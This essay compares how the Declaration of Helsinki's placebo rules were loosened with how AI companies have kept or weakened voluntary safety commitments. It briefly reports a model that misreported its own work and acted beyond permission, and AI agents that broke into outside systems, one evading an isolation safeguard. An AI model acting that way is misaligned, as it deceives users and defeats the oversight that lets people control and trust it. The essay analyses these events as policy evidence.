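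Huggett reported in the trade publication BioWorld that Discovery's new trial would enrol about 1,500 babies and compare Surfaxin with an existing surfactant. If the original plan had two equal groups of 325, the new trial was more than twice as large. The company also turned out not to need the placebo. BioWorld later reported favourable results from two late-stage trials, one of which tested whether Surfaxin was at least nearly as good as Curosurf, an approved drug made from pig lungs.

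### From "or" to "and"

The Surfaxin plan was an extreme case, but complaints about the 2000 text came from across the drug industry and research bodies, first in the United States and then in Europe. The WMA responded in 2002 with a note of clarification that changed the rule to allow placebos even where a proven treatment existed, either for compelling methodological reasons or for a minor condition in which patients ran no extra risk of serious or irreversible harm.

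Because the note joined its conditions with "or", a sponsor with a good enough methodological reason did not have to meet the condition about harm. The note therefore arguably permitted the kind of trial that had started the dispute. Kuroyanagi found it odd that no one objected. He thought the WMA's leaders had chosen a note rather than a new paragraph to avoid restarting the confrontation between rich and poor countries.

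In 2008 the WMA changed the "or" between its two conditions for placebo use to "and". Sponsors now needed a compelling methodological reason, and patients on placebo could not face any risk of serious or irreversible harm. The drafting group had members from Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. The Brazilian and South African associations still wanted to delete the placebo exception. As a compromise, the American association proposed a warning to take extreme care against abuse, but this satisfied neither association. PharmaTimes' *Revised Helsinki Declaration comes down hard on placebos* (2008) quoted the WMA as saying that it had refused "to bow to pressure from industry and government regulatory agencies". This claim was true of the change from the 2002 note, but the new text was still looser than the 2000 version.

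The WMA set up another working group on placebos straight after the vote because developing countries were still unhappy. The 2013 text still kept the exception, and it extended the same conditions to trials that give the control group a treatment less effective than the best proven one. It also counted only the additional risk of missing the best treatment, which makes sense because people with a serious disease are at risk of serious harm in any trial. In 2024 the WMA changed "less effective than" the best proven treatment to "other than". Researchers often don't know whether a substitute is less effective, and may be running the trial to find out.

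The table applies each version to the original Surfaxin plan, on the assumption that "best" means the best in the world.

| Version | What it allowed when a proven treatment existed | Surfaxin placebo group |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1989 | Best proven treatment for every patient; placebos not mentioned | Forbidden |
| 1996 | No placebo | Forbidden |
| 2000 | No placebo | Forbidden |
| 2002 (note) | Placebo for compelling methodological reasons, or for a minor condition without added risk of serious harm | Arguably allowed |
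| 2008 | Placebo for compelling methodological reasons, if there was no risk of serious harm | Forbidden |
| 2013 | As in 2008, but counting only added risk and covering weaker treatments | Forbidden |
| 2024 | As in 2013, but covering any treatment other than the best | Forbidden |

The long retreat from the 2000 rule did not legitimise the HIV trials that provoked it, since a baby infected with HIV has certainly suffered serious harm. The retreat mainly helped researchers who wanted to use placebos for less dangerous conditions.

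### Why the FDA left

In March 2001 the FDA told companies that its regulations referred to the 1989 version of the Declaration and that it would not use later ones. The 1989 text promised everyone the best proven treatment but did not mention placebos. The FDA evidently did not read that promise as a ban on them, since it had long accepted and even recommended placebo trials while that text was in its regulations. The 2000 version was much harder to read as anything but a ban. American officials told Skierka and Michels that the Declaration had been "reasonably ok on the matter of placebos" until then.

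The two sides were still talking in March 2008, when FDA representatives commented on the WMA's new draft at a symposium in Helsinki. In April, six months before the WMA voted, the FDA switched from the Declaration to Good Clinical Practice. American officials later said that the 2008 text had "largely repaired" the problem with placebos, but the FDA did not return to the Declaration.

Good Clinical Practice still required consent and ethics review, but its provision on placebos was much weaker. For foreign trials outside the FDA's own application process, the change removed the sentence that entitled every patient to the best proven treatment. The FDA had read that sentence loosely, so its decisions on particular trials may not have changed much. The change mattered more to critics, who could no longer accuse a sponsor of breaking a principle that American regulations cited. The WMA lost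 any prospect that the FDA would replace the 1989 text with a stricter one.

The FDA now looks to a separate international guideline on the choice of control groups. This guideline can allow a placebo even when an effective treatment saves lives, if the design limits the danger, for example by keeping the placebo period brief or moving patients to treatment as soon as they get worse. American officials surveyed said that researchers may deny patients an available treatment only if this causes discomfort and not harm. The Declaration's current rule is similar but is not limited to available treatments. This difference matters in cases like the Surfaxin plan, where the Latin American hospitals had no surfactant available.

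### What other regulators accept

The survey by Skierka and Michels gives the best picture of what drug regulators elsewhere do. None of the 32 regulators that completed it required placebo controls unconditionally when an effective treatment existed. Skierka and Michels write that twenty required them "in some instances", but "accepted" would be more accurate, because most of the twenty had ticked answers that limited placebos to diseases that don't threaten life or to trials where patients would suffer only temporary discomfort.

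Nine regulators said they always required standard treatment for the comparison group. Seven were African (Ghana, Kenya, Namibia, Senegal, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe), and the other two were from Cuba and Malaysia. This fits the position South Africa had taken at the WMA and suggests that regulators in poorer countries did not simply want whatever would attract foreign research.

In other answers, however, regulators in Uganda, Senegal, Britain and Israel also said that a placebo was appropriate if an effective treatment existed but was not available where the trial took place. Uganda and Botswana gave the high cost of existing treatment as a possible reason for using a placebo. People had defended the HIV trials with the same arguments fifteen years earlier. The questionnaire let officials tick several boxes, which may explain some of the contradictions, but the regulators clearly had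 not agreed on whether "best" meant the best treatment anywhere in the world.

They also interpreted the Declaration's vaguer terms differently. When asked what counted as a compelling methodological reason for using a placebo, Germany and Ghana mentioned assay sensitivity, Canada and Cuba mentioned conditions in which many patients respond to placebo, and Japan said there was none if an effective treatment existed. Yet Japan would consider placebo evidence for a drug that the FDA had already approved, provided the evidence was consistent with the Declaration. A company that designs its trials to suit the FDA can therefore sometimes use the results in a country with a stricter rule.

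### Pressure or correction

One way to read this history is that the WMA gave in to regulators and companies. It restated a clear rule in 2000, they complained within months, and by 2002 it had added a note that undid much of the rule. Kuroyanagi describes the note as a response to those complaints. The associations that held out longest, from Brazil and South Africa, came from the part of the world where the disputed trials took place. The FDA, whose objections had mattered most, abandoned the Declaration anyway.

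The other reading is that the WMA corrected a rule that was too strict. A literal ban would have stopped add-on trials and harmless studies of minor complaints. Melamed and colleagues preferred active controls in most schizophrenia research but thought a total ban would go too far, partly because existing drugs do little for symptoms such as withdrawal and apathy. Several bodies that don't sell drugs also disagreed with the WMA. *Microbicides Development Programme*, a paper about an HIV prevention trial in Tanzania, reports that later guidelines from Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a US bioethics commission, UNAIDS and an international council of medical science organisations all contradicted the demand for the highest possible standard of care. UNAIDS was not disinterested, however, because it had sponsored one of the disputed HIV trials.

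Each reading seems right about a different year. The 2002 note looks like a concession, because it went well beyond what add-on trials and minor conditions required and allowed methodological convenience to be weighed against serious harm. The 2008 text looks like a correction, because it removed the most dangerous part of the note and kept the part that reasonable critics had asked for.

Better evidence would have to come from a survey of every trial since about 1990 that tested a new treatment for a condition that already had a proven one. The survey would record each trial's control group, country and sponsor, and what happened to the patients on placebo. If the 2000 rule was too strict, relaxing it should have led mainly to more short placebo trials of mild conditions, in rich and poor countries alike. If the WMA gave in to powerful sponsors, relaxing the rule should have led to more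 placebo groups in trials of serious diseases, in places where patients had no other way to get treatment.

No one seems to have published such a count. The closest thing is Public Citizen's letter, which tallies surfactant trials in premature babies. Until 1991 every trial used a placebo, and for the next few years some used placebos and others used active controls. From 1996 onwards, five trials used active controls and none used a placebo. So researchers in this field gave up placebos well before the WMA restated its ban, most likely because 35 randomised trials had shown by 1993 that surfactants save lives. The Surfaxin plan would have brought placebos back.

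It would also help to know how often drugs that pass active-controlled trials later fail against a placebo. If many do, a ban on placebos would let useless drugs onto the market and harm future patients. If few do, many of the "compelling" methodological reasons for using a placebo may be about saving time and money.

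## How AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies, like the WMA, have rewritten rules that proved burdensome. But their rules are company promises, not a professional code. Each company decides what its own promises mean, and a researcher who leaves OpenAI for a start-up is no longer bound by OpenAI's promises.

These promises are still the closest evidence we have of how people in AI treat rules that nobody enforces. No association like the WMA writes rules for the people who build frontier models, so we can't observe whether they would follow such rules. Company promises have one advantage over the Declaration, because the people who make them also decide whether to train and release a model. If executives don't keep rules they chose and worded themselves, it's hard to see why they would keep stricter ones from a professional body with no power over them.

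### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The other commitments covered rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated pictures and sound, public reporting, research on social risks, and work on problems such as climate change.

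In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The weakest result was on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored nothing. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%. The gap apparently comes from Palantir, which their text counts among the eleven but their detailed scores credit in full.)

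Even the 53% average is generous. Fourteen companies got full marks on the four indicators for labelling AI-generated media, many of them because they had no models that produce pictures or sound. Without those indicators, the average falls to about 47%. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other actions contradicted those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation harder to detect.

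The companies did best on promises that already served their interests. All sixteen published what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Evidence of sharing non-public information with the government was found only for OpenAI and Anthropic, and evidence of giving trust and safety teams real authority was found only for Google and Inflection.

The scores measure public disclosure, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company might guard its model weights well and, for good reason, not disclose how.

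A high score also does not prove that the promise changed anything. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House this kind of testing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Signing early may have made the first group more careful, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely that those companies' practices already matched the commitments.

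To measure the effect of signing, researchers would have to compare how each company's practices changed after it signed with how practices changed over the same period at similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they have done, which would supply some of the data.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise. Nine of them had also signed in Washington, and the newcomers included xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable and how it would keep risks below them. It also agreed not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below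 those thresholds.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework. Twelve companies had done so by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded their frameworks. Two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original sixteen signatories, so six of the sixteen had not published one. xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

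Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores can't be compared with those for the White House commitments, because the companies never promised to meet these criteria. A more useful figure is 52%, the score a company could have reached by adopting the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks. Hardly any of the companies specified what level of capability would make them pause development, although refusing to develop was the strictest part of what they had promised in Seoul.

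The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, reached a similar verdict in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. It gave no company an overall grade above C+, or a grade above D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to establish that a company has broken a voluntary commitment. Google released the model to the public in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a report on its safety. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was honouring them. It had labelled the first release experimental, and the commitments set no deadline for publishing a safety report after a release.

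In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework, according to Fortune. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk for cybersecurity. The group said that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

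### When keeping a promise costs something

Publishing a framework costs little. Promises of money, computing power or delay are a better test, and companies have kept them less well.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team that would work on controlling superhuman AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

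Anthropic has a better record, but it also changed a promise just before the promise took effect. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. However, Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections. It applied them as a precaution, despite the burden on the company.

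OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all included some version of a promise to stop development, the most expensive promise a developer can make, in their first safety frameworks. All three later weakened that promise or made more of their safeguards depend on other companies.

| Company | First version | Later version | Later clause on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: no further development of a model whose risk remains critical despite safeguards | 2025: halt work on a model with Critical capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | May lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
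| Google DeepMind | 2024: would put deployment or development on hold, or add further checks, if safeguards were not ready | 2025: the response may include a hold | May adopt some measures only if other developers do |
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training whenever safety measures fall behind | 2026: delay if it leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant | Aims to match or exceed rivals' safety efforts |

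In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. To do so, it must confirm that the rival has released such a model, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that once a dangerous model is available elsewhere, everyone is at greater risk and its own caution can achieve less.

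Google DeepMind gave a similar reason in February 2025. It argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer of such models adopts them, so it presented those safeguards as recommendations to the industry.

Anthropic's change was the largest. Its first policy, from September 2023, allowed an exception to the pause only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. By October 2024 the company had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 it replaced the general promise to pause with a promise to report publicly and regularly on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, February 2026). Anthropic also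 argued that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025, but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework the same year and extended its safety reviews to some models it used only internally.

The companies' argument against unilateral pauses has some merit. If one careful developer stops for a year and three careless ones continue, the world may get the same dangerous model a few months later from one of them. It is also useful for a company to admit in advance what it won't do, since the public can then stop relying on it.

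But clauses of this kind are much less reassuring when several companies adopt them. If one developer sells a model with very weak safeguards, a second may lower its own to just above that level, and a third may cite both as a reason not to adopt anything stronger. The least careful company would then have loosened the standards of all three without any of them breaking a promise. The argument for these clauses also resembles the excuse Angell heard in the case for the HIV trials, that the harm was going to happen anyway. A second dangerous model still gives attackers another tool, though, and its safeguards may fail where the first model's held.

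If stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, the remedy is a rule that applies to all of them at once, and Amodei has since asked legislators for one. The clauses on pausing now offer little evidence of what unenforced rules can do, because the companies that wrote them have largely stopped claiming that such rules could make them pause.

### The model OpenAI did not release

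In October 2026 OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. It cancelled the launch in late September after researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report (Zeff, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

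Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users the truth about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

This is the best counterexample to AI companies' record of weakening their promises. No law required OpenAI to get approval for the release, and the model was more capable than anything the company had on sale. Several things probably helped the standard hold, and most would be missing in a harder case.

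For one thing, customers would have suffered. Someone who pays an AI agent to do a day's work needs to know whether it did the work, and doesn't want it entering other people's computer systems without permission, so a deceptive agent is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A model that follows instructions perfectly but could help a stranger make a weapon is different, because its buyers may be happy with it while other people bear the risk.

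The test was also clear enough to show when a model failed. Jain could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with the previous model and say that Astra was worse, much as a medical editor can compare two dates in a registry. The researchers who ran the tests worked for the company and could object before the launch. But outsiders couldn't check where OpenAI had set the threshold, so they have to take the company's word that it didn't lower the threshold for later models.

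The timing also mattered, because releasing a model with known faults of this kind would have been awkward in late September. AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer, including OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face hack, and OpenAI soon faced a class-action lawsuit over that breach. The Journal published its report on September 28, and the next day OpenAI's president was at the White House with the heads of five other companies to sign a safety accord.

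OpenAI had apparently been less careful only months before. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models before the Hugging Face hack. Executives had wanted faster testing, according to company emails seen by the Times, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. The company's written commitments can't explain why it was careful in September but not earlier, since it had made them long before. Public embarrassment and the threat of legal trouble are better explanations.

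OpenAI also did not have to wait long for a replacement. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026), so it lost perhaps a month or two. That matters in a fast market, and OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But a delay while engineers fix a faulty product is much easier to accept than an indefinite halt. OpenAI had also delayed a release in 2019, when it had no product to sell and kept back the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse.

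GPT-6.1 Astra would be stronger evidence if it had been a safe-looking, profitable model that its developer kept off the market purely because of the danger to outsiders, while a competitor was selling an equivalent.

### The White House accord of 2026

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a two-page document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign it.

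The companies agreed on four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, and to keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
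3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company acts.

The last two layers go beyond what the companies promised in 2023. The earlier commitments included outside testers, who were supposed to look for flaws in a model. An auditor under the accord examines whether the company's own system for catching flaws works, and reports to directors who can overrule management. Much of the rest of the accord is not new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies already followed several of the practices. OpenAI also had an internal mechanism to isolate its models from the internet, but the model in the Hugging Face breach got around it.

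Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but Duball reports that nobody announced any way to enforce it. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but argues that it leaves other questions unanswered.

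Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the most serious risks, and still keep its promise. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would profit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the criticism is right. The Boldt papers had shown medical editors that a claim of ethics approval means little when nobody knows which committee gave it.

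For two months the accord also had no dates. On December 3, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force, the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
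| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

This is a clear improvement. Wang and colleagues had complained that nobody could tell from the wording of the 2023 commitments when a company had fulfilled them. On New Year's Day, journalists can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor.

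However, the dates are mostly for setting things up. A company must hire an auditor by December 31, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board committee only has to "aim" to meet. None of the four layers involves publishing the auditor's findings, so the public may learn only that an audit exists. The minimum standards are internal, so each of the six companies can set its own.

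It isn't clear what happens to a company that misses a deadline. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but says any repercussions are unknown, while Stan calls the pledges voluntary. The government could still retaliate against a company that embarrassed it, as it did when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use. Fear of similar treatment may lead a company to hire its auditor on time. But this informal threat depends on what the administration wants, and in Anthropic's case it wanted fewer limits.

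The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start". The requirement to hire an outside auditor would be the easiest for legislators to copy, but someone would first have to define what counts as an auditor.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two other agreements from late 2026 give outsiders less to check.

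Companies that joined the Paris Call promised to share alerts about serious incidents. Recipients could in principle notice if a company had a public accident but never sent an alert. The promise of outside testing is too vague to check, and the signatories did not agree on common limits to risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

The Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises conferences, drafted them, and by early December the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. LaCasse reports that the ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always stays under human control. It is unclear whether the principles are binding. OpenAI's own tests could show that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor,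 but a signatory could release such a model and still maintain that it was honest by design.

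## Moving research to countries with weaker rules

A company that finds a law like New York's RAISE Act burdensome can try to do the same work elsewhere. Drug companies have run trials abroad for decades, a practice people in the industry call offshoring. Weak rules are only one of the attractions, and it is hard to tell how much they matter.

### How much research has moved

In *Ethical and Scientific Implications of the Globalization of Clinical Research* (2009), Glickman and colleagues counted the late-stage trials that the 20 largest American drug companies were recruiting for in November 2007. Of the 509 trials, 157 had no sites in the United States.

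The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) examined the medicines the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Eighty percent of the applications (97 of the 121 that gave locations) contained data from foreign trials, and 78% of all participants had enrolled abroad.

The foreign share of participants falls from 78% to about 69% without one trial in Sweden, which enrolled almost 83,000 people. UConn Today's *The FDA’s Lax Oversight of Research in Developing Countries Can Do Harm* (2021) cites the 78% in an argument about vulnerable people and regulatory loopholes, but 58% of those foreign participants were in Western Europe, where the rules were hardly weaker than America's.

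The argument does apply to many of the others. Central and South America supplied 26% of the foreign participants. Peru enrolled 13,628, the fourth-largest number of any country, and the FDA inspected no sites there. Across all countries, the FDA inspected investigators at 45 of 6,485 foreign sites (0.7%) and 102 of 5,459 American ones (1.9%). Inspections were rare in the United States too, but the FDA knew about American trials from the start. When a company ran an early trial abroad without filing an investigational new drug application, the agency might learn of it only when it received the results.

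Since then, China has become the largest single location for clinical trials by some counts. *China's Clinical Trial Registrations Surpass 5,000 for First Time in 2025* (Wu, 2026) reports 5,215 trials on the Chinese regulator's register in 2025, double the number in 2020. China also overtook the United States in phase 1 trials, which are usually a drug's first tests in people. *Can China Sustain Its Rise as a Global Pharmaceutical Innovator?* (Beyrer and Liu) gives a higher total for China, 7,100 trials, compared with 6,000 for the United States. Western Europe as a whole was still the most-used region, according to IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers.

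Little of the growth in China's clinical trials comes from American companies moving their research there. Most early trials in China test Chinese companies' own drugs, and American companies place only about one in twenty of their early trials there. The Chinese government did make trials easier to start. Asimov Press' *China's Clinical Trial Boom* explains that since 2017 a company can go ahead if the regulator raises no objection within 60 days. But the United States has a similar rule with a 30-day limit, so the reform brought China closer to American practice.

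### Cost, speed, patients and rules

Companies have several reasons to run trials in poorer countries. *Industry-sponsored clinical research outside high-income countries* mentions the large number of patients there, the complicated regulations in rich countries, and the chance to sell the drug in a growing market. A trial in Russia, Argentina or China could also cost half as much as one in the United States or Western Europe. Kermanimojarad (2020), in *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?*, argues that earlier researchers overstated the importance of cost, and that companies move trials mainly because they struggle to find enough participants at home.

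Some companies want patients who have had no treatment. If nearly everyone with a disease already takes a drug for it, few will volunteer for a trial that might give them a placebo. The Surfaxin plan relied on hospitals that had no surfactant. In a case like that, the company benefits from a poor health system and might not need to break any local rules.

Lighter oversight is hard to separate from speed, because a company that saves six months by going abroad may have done so by avoiding a regulator's questions. American start-ups often run their first human trials in Australia, a rich country that regulates research. An ethics committee there reviews the trial, and for most drugs the company only has to notify the national regulator. American health officials have responded with Operation Trialblazer, a programme meant to make first trials easier to start in the United States. Offshoring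 can therefore put pressure on the home country's rules.

Few researchers have tested whether strict rules drive trials away, and the evidence is thin. *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California* (Yom-Tov and Ofran, 2022), the most direct attempt, compared trial registrations before and after May 2018, when the European Union's privacy regulation placed new limits on the use of medical data. Industry-funded trials rose 18% in countries without such laws and did not change in countries with them. The increase tended to be larger in countries with fewer civil liberties.

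Relocation could explain this pattern, but so could other changes. For example, hospitals in Pakistan, Turkey and Egypt, three of the countries with the largest increases, may have been getting better at running trials. In the main registry, the number of trials in Europe and the United States did not change significantly, although it might have grown without the new laws. Yom-Tov and Ofran acknowledge that they can't prove causation.

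India has both relaxed and tightened its rules on drug trials. Until January 2005, trials of a foreign drug in India had to be one phase behind those abroad, so a drug in phase 3 in the United States could only be in phase 2 in India. The government wanted to stop foreign companies from trying out unsafe drugs on Indians. *Did relaxing clinical trial regulation enhance the stock of scientific knowledge* (Rake and Haeussler, 2019) found that after India dropped the rule, the number of phase 3 trials without an earlier Indian phase 2 trial increased until 2008, and that most of the sponsors were based in countries with a long history of such research. But medical journal editors also began to require trial registration in 2005, so the registry used in the study would probably have shown a jump anyway.

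In 2013, after public anger about deaths in clinical trials, India's Supreme Court halted new trials until the government could monitor them. Applications fell from 480 in 2012 to 207 in 2013, and approvals from 253 to 73, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical research*. NIH cancelled about 40 trials. But International Business Times reports that approvals had already fallen from 500 in 2010 to 325 in 2011, so the decline began before the court's order. Sponsors may have been deterred more by uncertainty than by strict rules, and these figures don't show whether the missing trials moved to another country or never happened.

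Other evidence suggests that strict rules do not drive large amounts of research abroad. *The Impact Of Regulatory Stringency On The Foreign Direct Investment* covers 20 drug companies in 19 markets and finds no link between strict regulation and how much the companies invested, though a company can run a trial in a country without building anything there. In 2001, President Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. American scientists then produced perhaps a third less of this research than they otherwise would have, but few of them seem to have emigrated. After California voted in 2004 to spend $3 billion on the field, some moved there instead. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* reports that these scientists preferred countries with permissive policies, but scientists who state this preference in a survey may not act on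 it.

Strict rules probably cause some trials to move to countries with weaker rules, especially early trials that need little equipment, but nobody has shown that this happens on a large scale.

### Kano, St Kitts and Próspera

Averages can hide serious abuses. In 1996 a meningitis epidemic that killed more than 15,000 Africans reached Kano, in northern Nigeria. Pfizer sent researchers to a hospital in the city to test Trovan, an antibiotic it was developing. Analysts expected the drug to earn up to $1 billion a year in the United States. The researchers enrolled about 200 children and gave half of them Trovan and half ceftriaxone, an established drug. Doctors Without Borders was offering free, effective treatment at the same hospital. The families later said no one had told them about that treatment or that their children were in an experiment. Pfizer said nurses had explained the trial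 and the parents had consented verbally.

Five children died on Trovan and six on ceftriaxone, but these similar numbers don't show that the drugs were equally effective. Lenzer (2011), in *Pfizer settles with victims of Nigerian drug trial*, notes that Pfizer admitted giving some of the ceftriaxone group a third of the recommended dose because the injections were painful. Too low a dose of the old drug makes the new one look better by comparison. Pfizer also never reported what happened to ten of the children.

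A panel of Nigerian experts concluded that Pfizer's 1996 drug trial in Nigeria was illegal and breached the Declaration of Helsinki, but the government did not release their report. The Washington Post obtained a copy in 2006, and Deseret News' *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial* reprints the Post's account. The Nigerian doctor whom Pfizer named as principal investigator admitted that he had written the ethics committee's approval letter after the trial and backdated it. Pfizer had sent the letter to the FDA, which required proof of prior ethics review even for foreign trials. The panel found that Pfizer's American staff, rather than the doctor, had been in charge of the trial.

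The FDA never approved Trovan for American children, and in 1999 it severely restricted the drug for adults after reports of liver damage and deaths. JURIST's *Pfizer finalizes settlement with Nigeria state in drug testing lawsuit* (2009) reports that Kano's government sued Pfizer in 2007 for $2.75 billion and settled two years later for $75 million. Pfizer denied wrongdoing throughout. The Abdullahi ruling let the families' American lawsuit go ahead, and in 2011, fifteen years after the drug trial, four families received $175,000 each.

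William Halford, a professor at Southern Illinois University, ran a trial on the Caribbean island of St Kitts without even the letter that Pfizer had to show the FDA. In the spring of 2016 he began injecting 20 people with a live, weakened herpes virus that he hoped would work as a vaccine. Most were Americans who flew in for the injections, according to KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*. Neither the FDA nor an ethics committee oversaw the trial. Investors, including Peter Thiel, put $7 million into the research.

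Halford died of cancer in June 2017. KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched Rogue Trial* describes participants who were worried about side effects and could no longer turn to him. He had also injected people in Illinois hotel rooms in 2013. One of them feared that the vaccine had given him a second type of herpes, and experts told KFF Health News that this was possible (*Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S.*). Halford could therefore escape oversight without leaving the United States, though running the later trial on a foreign island probably helped.

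The university shared in the vaccine's patent, but a spokeswoman told Scientific American that the university had learned of the trial only after it ended. SIU School of Medicine (2018) also stated that Halford's role had not obliged him to take the trial to its ethics committee, though the published statement still has an editor's query, "accurate?", after that sentence. KFF Health News reported that three participants sued Halford's company, Rational Vaccines. Bloom reported in *Rational Vaccines Continues to Battle Herpes, This Time According to the Playbook* that three years after Halford's death the company was developing vaccines again, this time under the normal rules. It would have had little chance of selling a vaccine in the United States without following them.

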